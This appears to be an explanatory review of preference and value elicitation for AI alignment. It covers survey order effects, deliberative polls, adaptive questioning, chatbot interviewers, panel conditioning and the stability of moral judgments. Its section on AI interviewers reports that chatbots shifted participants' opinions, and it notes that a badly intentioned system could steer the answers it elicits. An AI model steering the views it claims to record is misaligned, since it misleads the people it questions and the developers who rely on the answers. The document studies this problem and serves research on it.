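Residents should also be able to say they have no opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. But Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that some people who could have answered also choose "no opinion" to save effort, especially late in a questionnaire. The town could instead ask everyone for an answer and only then ask how much thought they had given the matter, so that the second question can't change the first answer.

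This design is expensive. To estimate a percentage to within about five points either way, the town needs roughly 400 answers, because

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049

where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent confidence and 0.5 stands for an evenly divided town, the hardest case to measure. Ten topics in two wordings make 20 versions, which need 8,000 answers. If a fifth of residents choose "no opinion", the town has to approach 10,000 people. Had it put all ten questions to everyone in a single wording, 500 people would have been enough.

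A compromise is to ask each person about five unrelated topics in random order, which reduces the number of people needed to 2,000. But the topics may be more related than they look. The town could check by comparing people who got the tram question first with people who got it later, but only about 80 of the 400 answers to each version would come from the first group, so the comparison could easily miss a ten-point shift.

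Even 10,000 first answers describe the town and not any one resident. To learn about an individual, a system also has to use other people's answers. If people who read the word "handmade" offered 8 more for the violin on average, the system could subtract 8 from a woman's price to estimate what she would have said without the word. This is close to Armstrong's remedy, but it uses other people's answers instead of longer observation. It works only if the word affects most people in the same way, and an average can't show whether it does.

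### Recording reflected answers

An interviewer who wants carefully considered answers can start with practice questions about something unimportant, such as a mug or a bus pass. People who have never put a price on an imaginary purchase can learn from this practice that zero is an acceptable answer and that any money they spend would leave them less for other things.

Participants then read the information, which for the tram line would include the route, the cost, the expected number of passengers and what else the money could buy. Supporters and opponents should both check the text, because a designer rarely notices her own slant. A text with the same number of arguments on each side is still unbalanced if one side's are weak, so it is better to let each side write its own case. Half the participants should read the case against the tram first.

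Participants then write down reasons for each side, including the side they reject. Someone who defends only her first answer will probably become more attached to it, just as people in the Swedish experiments became more attached to the false answers they argued for.

After that, the participant sees all her answers together and can revise them. The interviewer should avoid saying that two answers conflict, because people can remove a conflict by changing a good answer to fit an arbitrary one. It is more neutral to ask whether she would like to change anything and to make it just as easy to leave the answers as they are.

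The final question is which answer the participant wants to stand. This tests whether she endorses the change in her answer, which is one of the tests of whether the change is legitimate. An immediate reply is weak evidence, because people who have just spent an hour thinking will seldom say that the hour made their judgment worse. Asking again a week later is a better test and takes little extra effort.

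Deciding whether to also ask for an opinion at the start is harder. Without a first answer, nobody can tell what the reflection changed, but a participant who has stated her opinion may feel bound by it. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations about feminism, reduced this risk by asking only one question about feminism and placing it among questions about social media and climate change. Researchers can also ask only a random half of the participants for a first answer.

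### Helping people build a value

Economists use contingent valuation to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river, by asking people what they would pay. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) that most people have no such price in mind. They thought interviewers should work less like archaeologists uncovering existing values and more like architects helping people build values they can defend.

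Their constructive approach borrows from decision analysis. The interviewer helps people list what matters to them in a decision, rate each option on each point, and decide how much weight each point deserves. Suppose a woman comparing two plans for a wetland gives birds a weight of 0.5, flood protection 0.3 and public access 0.2. She scores the first plan 80, 40 and 50 out of 100 on these three points, and the second 40, 90 and 60.

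First plan: 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 62
Second plan: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 59

Points are converted into money only once, at the end. If she would give up 10 points to avoid paying $20 more in tax, the difference of 3 points is worth $6 to her. The constructive approach therefore relies mostly on comparisons, which gave steadier results than prices in the noise experiments.

Anyone can inspect the weights and see which ones decided the result. But how the interviewer divides up the list influences the weights. If she splits one point into two, such as "rare birds" and "common birds", people tend to give the pair more combined weight than they gave the single point. The process is also slow, so it suits small groups better than national samples.

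In *Learning Design Contingent Valuation* (2008), Ian Bateman and colleagues designed a survey that let people learn as they answered. An expert panel advising the American government had recommended asking each person one yes-or-no question about a single price. Many surveys add a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no, but the two answers usually imply different values, and the first price tends to affect the second answer. Bateman's team repeated this two-price format for several schemes to improve the living conditions of farm animals. These discrepancies appeared at first but had largely gone by the last scheme. The team concluded that people had learned their preferences through repetition, and rejected the idea that an arbitrary starting price had fixed them.

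This seems to contradict the noise experiments, in which the starting amount still mattered after nine rounds. One possible explanation is that people in the animal survey were learning how the questions worked. Someone who sees that a second price always follows will stop treating it as a trick or an opening for bargaining. Her answers would then become more consistent, even though she had learned nothing new about how much she cares about hens. Practice rounds are still useful in that case, because confusion about the format isn't part of anyone's values.

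### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. The organisers first poll a random, representative sample. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they answer the same poll again (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026).

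In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas taking part in a poll called America in One Room, which covered immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions before and after the weekend but did not attend. Among Republicans who attended, the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to return to their home countries before applying to come legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive social programmes.

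The control group makes it unlikely that news events caused these shifts, but it cannot show which part of the weekend did. Participants may have learned something from the briefing, or they may have found it awkward to defend a harsh policy in front of people it would affect. Fishkin would probably count both as deliberation. A critic could reply that politeness wears off once participants go home, which is a reason to poll them again months later.

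Hewitt and his co-authors tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls, including the one near Dallas, and had 4,088 people each talk to one of six AI models. A quarter of them, the control group, talked about travel. The other conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of participants said that the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations about policy, but the control group showed no such pattern.

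Yet the average gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls. A plausible reason is that a chatbot can supply the facts and arguments people would hear at a deliberative poll, but not the experience of meeting political opponents. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts may have different causes, and do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

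### Adaptive questioning

Long questionnaires tire people, so designers often choose each question based on the answers so far. Suppose they want to find out how much a woman would pay for the violin, somewhere between 0 and 80. They could ask her about 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 70, which takes seven questions. Or they could ask about 40, then about 20 or 60 depending on her answer, and then halve the range once more, which takes three questions and is just as precise. But if she would really pay 25 and says yes to 40 by mistake, they will never ask about a lower amount, and they will put her price between 40 and 50 even if she answers the other questions carefully.

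Computer scientists call this approach active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined its use for moral judgments, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The system describes each patient by d features, such as age or number of dependants, and usually assumes that the person judging gives every patient a score

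u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and chooses the patient with the higher score. Its task is to learn the weights w. One method always presents the pair of patients that the current estimate finds hardest to separate. A Bayesian method keeps track of many plausible sets of weights and looks for a pair on which they clearly disagree.

Both methods assume that the weights stay the same whatever the system asks, that the formula resembles how the person decides, and that careless answers are rare. Keswani and colleagues doubt that moral judgments meet these conditions. They cite a study in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. Many people's weights varied considerably from day to day, and on some repeated pairs people departed from their usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

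To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated people with random weights, asked each up to 50 questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new choices the system predicted correctly. When the weights stayed the same, both adaptive methods beat a system that picked pairs at random. The researchers then made the simulated people change their preferences partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one or by adopting entirely new weights.

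With five features and an early change to the most important one, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questioning again within about ten questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to suit the person's old preferences, and they kept relying on the answers given before the change.

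Other departures from the assumptions did less harm. When simulated people used a decision tree, which works by rules such as "prefer anyone over 50", adaptive questioning had little or no advantage. The Bayesian method worked well despite noise that affected only the final choice. But when the weights varied from question to question, neither method was much better than random.

These simulations probably understate the problem, because the simulated people changed their minds at a fixed moment, regardless of what the system had asked. In a real interview, the questions may cause the change. Adaptive questioning also concentrates on pairs that a person finds nearly equal, and if Brehm's experiment is a guide, these are the choices that change people most. It also asks each person a different sequence of questions, so the researcher can't cancel out order effects by averaging over random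 orders.

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. That makes sense if the aim is to record the answers people reach after reflection, but it discards the early answers that Armstrong would keep. A designer who wants first answers should ask random questions, which requires more people. In either case, she could ask everyone a few identical questions before the adaptive part begins, so that some answers are given under the same conditions.

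### Interviews by chatbot

A language model can make questioning much more adaptive, because it can write a new question in response to anything a person says. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas tested this idea in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Their model asked people open questions or invented borderline cases, for example about when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. It often predicted people's judgments better from their replies than from instructions or labelled examples they had written themselves. People found the conversation less effort and said that it raised considerations they had not anticipated. This makes the method useful for learning what people think after reflection, but unsuitable for recording what they thought beforehand.

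In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to assemble the values of a whole population rather than individual preferences. Moral Graph Elicitation, their method, used a GPT-4 chatbot to interview 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive requests that someone might send to an AI system. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent wants to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

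Participants said what the system should consider in its reply. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked what good the rule was meant to protect, when the person had lived by that value, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied with it, and 97 per cent ended up with one.

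GPT-4 also wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. Where most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Its ranking counts chains of votes, so if one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, both votes count towards D. The researchers preferred this to averaging because people's values improve as they learn, and averaging would lose what the quickest learners had found out.

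Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. This is good evidence that people accept the process, but not that they held the values before the interview. People can adopt an answer that someone else supplied, as in the choice-blindness experiments, and here they had helped to edit it. Participants also said they came out with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but they would say this whether the interview had uncovered a value or helped them construct one.

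Klingefjord and colleagues have a partial reply. Their interviewer asks about past choices, and inventing a history of acting on a value is harder than agreeing with a slogan. They also found that people who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as the others, and took this as a sign that the method resists propaganda. But an interviewer who could lead anyone to an agreeable card would produce the same result. The stories are another risk, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

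A better test would be to interview the same people twice, some months apart, using chatbots that open the conversation differently. If both interviews led to much the same card, the value probably did not come from the interviewer. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand to describe a few difficult choices they had made, and have strangers judge whether the card fits those choices.

### Whether AI interviewers shift the views they record

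The closest experiments on this question used chatbots as discussion partners, and a discussion partner talks more freely than an interviewer should. Frantzi and colleagues had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o, since retired, for about ten minutes. Before and after, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. A control group recorded their opinions without a partner.

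When the researchers gave the model no position to defend, people still moved about 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to the control group. Telling the model to hold that position increased the shift to 0.96 points, while telling it to hold the opposite one moved people 0.38 points the other way. The study covers only one topic and one model, and some people may just have felt more comfortable voicing certain opinions after the conversation. Still, it shows that a chatbot is not neutral just because its instructions leave out a point of view.

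The transcripts suggest why. In 73 per cent of the conversations without an assigned position, the model brought in facts or examples that the person had not mentioned. It praised people's remarks in nearly all of them. Praise was not associated with changes of opinion, so a designer should probably worry more about new arguments. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 1,058 people about the economic effects of AI, with instructions to acknowledge opinions without judging them and not to suggest answers. Such instructions address the right danger, but testing whether they work requires a comparison with people who were not interviewed.

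Asking respondents whether the interviewer was fair cannot replace that comparison. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality and clarity. But the people who discussed feminism found the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took, even though it had changed some groups' views much more than others'.

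The order of the questions can limit how much an interview changes people's answers. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one group of participants answered four extra questions, including one about a rule and a time they had broken it. They answered these after deciding the moral dilemmas, so the extra questions could not influence their decisions. The researchers accepted that the dilemmas might influence the answers to the extra questions. In general, the answers that a study most needs to keep unaltered should be collected first, and the long conversation should come last.

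### Asking people how they want to be asked

If answers depend so much on how a question is phrased, one could let people choose the phrasing. According to Armstrong, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah has defended a version of this idea. On this view, an AI system need not work out all of human values by itself. It can explain the options and their consequences and ask people what they prefer. When the answer would depend on the phrasing, it can ask them how they would want the question phrased.

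Armstrong objects that a system needs to understand people's values quite well before it can do this. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall. To know when to ask it, the system must know that people care about cats. It must also interpret the replies and recognise which differences in phrasing people would consider important. A system with bad intentions could follow the procedure exactly and still get whatever answers it liked.

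One reader replied that a well-meaning human could help an alien without knowing what the alien would want on reflection. She would first learn how it thinks, and act cautiously until she had. Armstrong answered that without such an understanding, she would only be projecting human assumptions onto the alien. They seem to agree that the helper has to learn a lot first, but to disagree about how hard this is. Armstrong thinks feedback might work when combined with other ways of learning values, with each improving the other.

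A further difficulty is that the answer to a question about how people want to be asked also depends on its wording. A man who is asked whether he wants "the full facts" will say yes, but he may say no to "forty pages of figures". Asking him how to word that question raises the same problem again. Even so, the proposal is useful for modest purposes. A patient can say that she wants to hear the risks as numbers out of 100, or that she wants a night to think before she decides. She can set these rules before she knows which choice they will favour, and the same few preferences can apply to many later questions. She is less able to choose the order of the cases, because she can't know how each order would affect her.

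| Choice | What speaks for it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One question per person on each topic | Nothing earlier on the topic can influence the answer | Needs many people and says little about any one of them |
| Information, reasons and revision | People know what they are judging | The designer's slant passes for reflection |
| Constructive approach | Shows which weights decided the result | The weights depend on how the analyst divides the list |
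| Repeated practice | Removes confusion about the format | Consistent answers look like discovered values |
| Deliberative poll | People hear from opponents and experts | Costly, and politeness may look like persuasion |
| Adaptive questioning | Fewer questions if preferences are stable | Early answers misdirect later questions |
| Chatbot interview | Can follow up anything a person says | The interviewer supplies the arguments it then records |
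| Asking people how to ask | People can set some of the rules in advance | The answer depends on how the interviewer describes the options |

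## Measuring how far the asking moved the answers

A researcher who has chosen one of these designs still doesn't know how much her questions changed the answers. She can ask the same people again and count how many answer differently, but this count can overstate or understate the effect of her questions.

On Zaller and Feldman's account, people with a steady leaning still sometimes switch sides. If someone has a 0.9 probability of picking plan A over plan B each time they are asked, two of their answers will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though their values have not drifted and the questions have had no effect.

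More interviews help a little, because drift should make answers differ more often the further apart in time they are. Converse did not find this pattern among American voters. If the man's probability of picking A falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over two weeks, his first and last answers will differ 42 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). But this pattern would show only that he drifted, and something other than the interviews, such as a talk with his brother-in-law, may have changed his mind.

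The questions may have affected the answers even when the count is low. A woman who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, a measurement effect that makes her answers look steady when she would have said something else by now without the first interview.

### Comparing people with and without an earlier interview

To isolate the effect of asking, a researcher needs some people she has not asked before. Suppose a town picks 800 residents and measures their support for a tram line on a scale from 0 to 100. It interviews 400 of them, chosen at random, in both March and June, and their average rises from 60 to 68. It interviews the other 400 only in June, and they average 63.

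Total change in the March group: 68 − 60 = 8
Drift from other causes: 63 − 60 = 3
Measurement effect: 68 − 63 = 5

The subtraction works because people were chosen at random for the March interview, so the June-only group would also have averaged about 60 in March. Chen and Risen use a similar comparison in their control for the effect of choosing, in which some people rated everything twice before they chose.

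"About 60" leaves room for error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two groups of 400 has a 95 per cent margin of

1.96 × √(20²/400 + 20²/400) ≈ 2.8

The effect of asking could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, and the drift could be close to zero. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people.

Dropout is a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. If people who like trams are more willing to come back in June, the March group's average will rise even if nobody changes their mind. The town could compare the March and June answers of only the people who came back, but the June-only group would still include people who would not have returned for a second interview. The town could do better by also interviewing the June-only group in March about something unrelated, such as libraries. Similar numbers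 should then drop out of both groups, though the tram interview may put off different people than the library interview does.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions, so the town should also check whether answers vary more in the March group than in the other group. Even this doesn't show how the March interview affected any one resident, because the town can't observe the same person's answers both with and without it.

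### Solomon's four groups

Researchers often hand out a briefing or do something else between two interviews, and the first interview may change how people respond to it. Campbell and Stanley's handbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) gives the example of a film against antisemitism that also contains a love story. Some viewers might enjoy the love story without noticing the social message, but they would almost certainly notice it if they had just filled in a 100-item test of their attitudes to Jews.

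Richard Solomon published a design in 1949 that can detect this. It has four randomly assigned groups, one for every combination of having or not having the first interview and having or not having the treatment. Suppose the town adds another 800 residents, divides them in the same way, and sends them a briefing about the tram line in May. The average support in June might be:

| | Briefing in May | No briefing |
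|---|---|---|
| Interviews in March and June | 79 | 68 |
| Interview in June only | 70 | 63 |

The briefing raises support by 7 points among people without a March interview (70 − 63) and by 11 points among people with one (79 − 68). The 4-point difference is an interaction, meaning the March interview made people more responsive to the briefing. If the town had interviewed everyone in the study in March, it would have estimated the briefing's effect at 11 points. That estimate would be too high for the rest of the population, who would read the briefing without an earlier interview.

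In Solomon's own study, by contrast, pupils who took a spelling test beforehand gained less from spelling training than pupils who did not. Campbell and Stanley found that the few published studies of their time showed either no interaction or a weakening like the one Solomon found, although researchers often told anecdotes about first tests making people more receptive.

Interactions are also hard to detect. With 400 people in each group and the same spread of scores, the margin of error on the 4-point interaction is about 3.9 points, so 1,600 interviews in June would barely distinguish it from chance. Campbell and Stanley thought the extra information might not justify more than double the effort. They wanted researchers to make more use of the bottom row alone, which measures the effect of the briefing on people who have had no earlier interview. That is good advice for studying briefings,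 but studying the effect of asking requires at least one group with an earlier interview.

Whether the effect of an earlier question is a distortion depends on where the results will apply. Campbell and Stanley point out that schoolchildren take tests all the time, so an effect of testing is part of ordinary schooling, whereas an attitude interview is unusual for most adults. Questions are also routine for someone whose AI assistant often asks what she prefers. The assistant's developers need to know how her answers develop under regular questioning, and they would learn less about that from people who have never been questioned.

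People may also behave differently because they know they are in a study, and this affects every group. Campbell and Stanley admired a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page, in which teachers rolled a die to decide which pupils would get written comments on an ordinary test, then measured the effect on the next ordinary test. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils realised they were in an experiment. The town could similarly add the tram question to a random half of the forms residents already fill in, but it would have to consider whether people should know what their answers are for.

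### Surveys that return to the same people

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, often over many years. Survey researchers call the measurement effect that builds up over these interviews "panel conditioning". In a rotating panel, new people join at regular intervals, so researchers can compare them with people who have already had one or two interviews. This resembles the comparison between the town's two groups, as long as the researchers account for dropouts.

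The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, has such a panel. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) used the panel's interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found convincing evidence of conditioning in at least some questions. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little evidence that conditioning affects the estimates from Pew's national panel. These findings are compatible, because conditioning can affect a few questions in a survey without affecting hundreds of others.

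Earlier interviews might affect answers to difficult attitude questions the most, since more people have to work out an answer. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, compared experienced respondents with newcomers on such questions. Newcomers said "don't know" significantly more often, but among people who gave an answer, they found no systematic difference between the two groups' preferences. Experienced respondents may have formed opinions since their first interview. They may also just have learned that interviewers prefer an answer to a "don't know", in which case some of the extra answers are non-attitudes.

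Conditioning can also make answers more accurate. NORC's *Panel Conditioning* (2023) notes that respondents who have seen a topic before have had time to think about it, but that data become less accurate when earlier surveys have changed what people really think or do. Pollsters worry about such changes because the panel then no longer represents the public, but someone who wants considered answers might welcome both the extra thought and the changes.

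Most changes in people's answers between interviews do not last. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey's panels between 2006 and 2014. It compared a model in which people keep updating their attitudes with one in which their attitudes fluctuate around settled dispositions. Most of the change looked like short-term movement or measurement error, which fits the settled model better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. The analysis does not show how much of the change was caused by the interviews themselves.

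Researchers can learn more by varying the amount of questioning on purpose. ZPID's *Mechanisms of Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies* describes a project by two German institutes and Utrecht University that randomly varies the interval between surveys and how often people get identical questions. It examines three possible mechanisms: people reflect on the topic, they learn to get through the questions with less effort, or they become more or less concerned with making a good impression. An effect caused by reflection might need time between interviews to develop, while one caused by saving effort should depend more on how many times people have seen the questions.

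### When the scale means something new

A person can give the same answer twice and mean different things by it. Health researchers call this response shift, and they have studied it because patients often rate their quality of life about as highly after a serious illness as before it. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished changes in a person's internal standard for the scale, in what matters most to them, and in what they take the question to be about. All three complicate the measurement of health, but someone measuring values wants to detect changes in what matters most, so only the other two get in the way.

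Suppose a woman rates how much farm animals' welfare matters to her at 7 out of 10. After an hour of questions about hens and pigs, she says 7 again. In the then-test, she rates how much it mattered to her before the interview, using the scale as she understands it now, and she says 5.

Change by her present standard: 7 − 5 = 2
Change in the standard: 5 − 7 = −2

On this reading, she cares more than she did, but the interview has also shown her how much a person could care, so a 7 now means caring more than it used to. The two changes cancel out, and an ordinary comparison of her answers shows no change.

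In 1979, George Howard and colleagues reported five studies of training programmes in which participants rated themselves before the programme, then afterwards rated both how they were now and how they had been at the start. The difference between the two ratings made afterwards agreed better with other evidence of change, such as interviews and performance, than the difference between the original and final ratings did. A change in participants' standards affects randomised experiments too, because if the programme changes only the trained group's standard, the two groups no longer use the same scale at the end.

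But the then-test depends on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember the past as worse than it was. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed this in 1984 with students in a study skills course. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list did not. The course had not improved anyone's grades. So a then-test can also make it look as if people changed when they didn't, and the woman may have answered 5 only because she thinks an hour of questions ought to have affected her. If the interviewer also gives the then-test to people who spent the hour on something else, the interviewer can at least find out how much of the gap comes from looking back.

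### Choosing between kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments. One is the kidney-patient experiment that made Keswani and his colleagues doubt adaptive questioning, in which people compared 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. Both experiments repeated the same six pairs in every session, swapping the patients' sides and reordering their features so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

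The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a more complicated one. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 and 52. For each repeated pair they calculated

response stability = times the person made her more frequent choice ÷ times she saw the pair

In the larger study, nearly everyone agreed about three of the six pairs, and average stability on those pairs was at least 99 per cent. The other three were controversial. In one, participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. Participants were almost evenly split on this pair, and on average they departed from their own usual choice about 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants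 made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial pairs as 10 to 18 per cent, although the averages they list for individual pairs lie between 10 and 14. These figures count how often people depart from their usual choice, which is lower than how often their answers differ between two sessions. Someone who departs 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The measure also makes people look steadier than they are, because researchers identify the usual choice only after seeing the answers. Someone who answered the same pair ten times by tossing a coin would appear to make their usual choice about 62 per cent of the time on average, rather than 50.

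Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. In the larger study people had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Stability depended most on how close the decision was. The researchers scored both patients in each pair, using weights estimated from each participant's choices. Choices were less stable when the two scores were closer (on the controversial pairs, stability and the difference in scores had a correlation of 0.43).

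We would expect this from a person whose values are not changing. In the Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights, a person chooses the higher-scoring option 90 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 2.2, but only 60 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.4. Researchers can't just leave out the close decisions, because those reveal the most about how a person weighs the features.

The researchers also looked for changes in the participants' decision rules. They trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Sixty answers are not enough to determine anyone's rule exactly, so some disagreement was inevitable. To find out how much, the researchers invented a participant who followed a strict rule without exception, and models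 of this participant agreed on only about 88 per cent of pairs. They took the gap between 80 and 88 as evidence that real people's rules had changed between sessions.

The gap may simply reflect slips, which real people would make even if their rules stayed the same and the invented participant never made. Slips make models from different sessions disagree more. A fairer comparison would use invented participants who depart from a fixed rule as often as real people depart from their usual choices. Models of different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs, hardly less than models of the same person. However, the models of different people had learned from all of each person's sessions, while those of the same person had learned from one session each, and the extra data may have narrowed the difference.

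### A larger group and four kinds of participant

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average.

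The patients now differed in up to eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In one of the hardest pairs, one patient had waited longer, could work more hours after the transplant, had no convictions for violent crime and was of normal weight. The other had more children to support, would gain more years of life, did not drink and was less likely to reject the kidney, but had two convictions and was underweight. Average instability ranged from 6 per cent on the easiest pairs to 20 per cent on the hardest. People's answers were less stable when the two patients scored about the same by that person's own weights, when the person used more features, and when they took longer to answer.

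To measure changes in people's decision rules, Keswani and colleagues again fitted a model to each session, but they corrected for agreement that would arise by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.6. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the number and the accompanying figure are negative. The decline is better evidence of drift than the instability itself, because a person who applies a fixed rule and makes mistakes at a constant rate should be as consistent after a long gap as after a short one. But the correlation is weak, so the time between sessions explains very little of the difference between models.

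The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure. "Steady" in this table means steadier than the typical participant.

| Choices on repeated pairs | Rule from session to session | People | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Became simpler |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Became simpler, from a more complex start |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Stayed complex |
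| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Stayed complex, while the weights kept shifting |

They measured complexity by how evenly a person's decisions depended on the features. If s₁ to s₈ are the shares of importance that the model gives to the eight features, complexity is

−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₈ ln s₈)

which is 0 for someone who uses a single feature, about 0.69 for someone who uses two equally, and about 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. In both groups with steady choices, complexity fell from session to session (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19), mainly because people relied more on the feature that was already most important to them.

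The researchers suggest that people may have become tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most, or that they may have started with a complicated view and worked out a simpler one that they preferred. An AI system should ignore the simpler rule in the first case and adopt it in the second. A third possibility is that people's rules only appeared to become simpler. When someone answers a few pairs at random, a model fitted to her 60 answers will assign some importance to features she never considers. If practice made people more consistent, their rules would look simpler even if they had not changed. For the same reason, some of the people with unsteady choices may have had simpler rules than the ones fitted to their answers.

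There are also reasons to be cautious about the shifting weights of the least stable group. The measure adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall, which partly explains its strong correlation with session number in this group (0.74). This group did change more than the others, but its members also answered faster than people with unsteady choices but steady rules, so some may not have been paying much attention.

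These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group that was steady on both. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together showed a difference of only 5 percentage points, but it made more errors in every group.

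The 16 points don't show that anyone's values had drifted. If a woman follows a fixed rule but departs from it at random 15 per cent of the time, even a system that knew her rule perfectly would mispredict about 15 per cent of her choices. The researchers also ran a more informative test, training networks on one session at a time and using them to predict choices in later sessions. For the least stable group, errors became more frequent the further ahead the networks had to predict. This increase was clear for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session, and fell just short of statistical significance for the second. It was only a few percentage points, while the group's initial error was around 20 per cent or more, so most of the error was present from the start.

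### The same dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked whether people who change their moral judgments do so for reasons. They gave participants six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then repeated the dilemmas in two more rounds, each six to eight days after the last. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 288 participants for the first two rounds and 241 for all three. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it".

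About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from approving of the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. Those that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so they weren't just hovering around the middle. The share that changed sides depended on the dilemma. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren 2020) describes one in which a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. On that dilemma 20 per cent changed sides, compared with 8 per cent when a surgeon could kill a patient to give his organs to five others.

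Rehren found that judgments about such artificial cases were about as stable as people's agreement with general moral statements in two established questionnaires. The kidney choices may be less stable than any of these. If people change sides between two rounds 14 per cent of the time, they depart from their usual answer only about 8 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people in the kidney experiments could not choose a midpoint.

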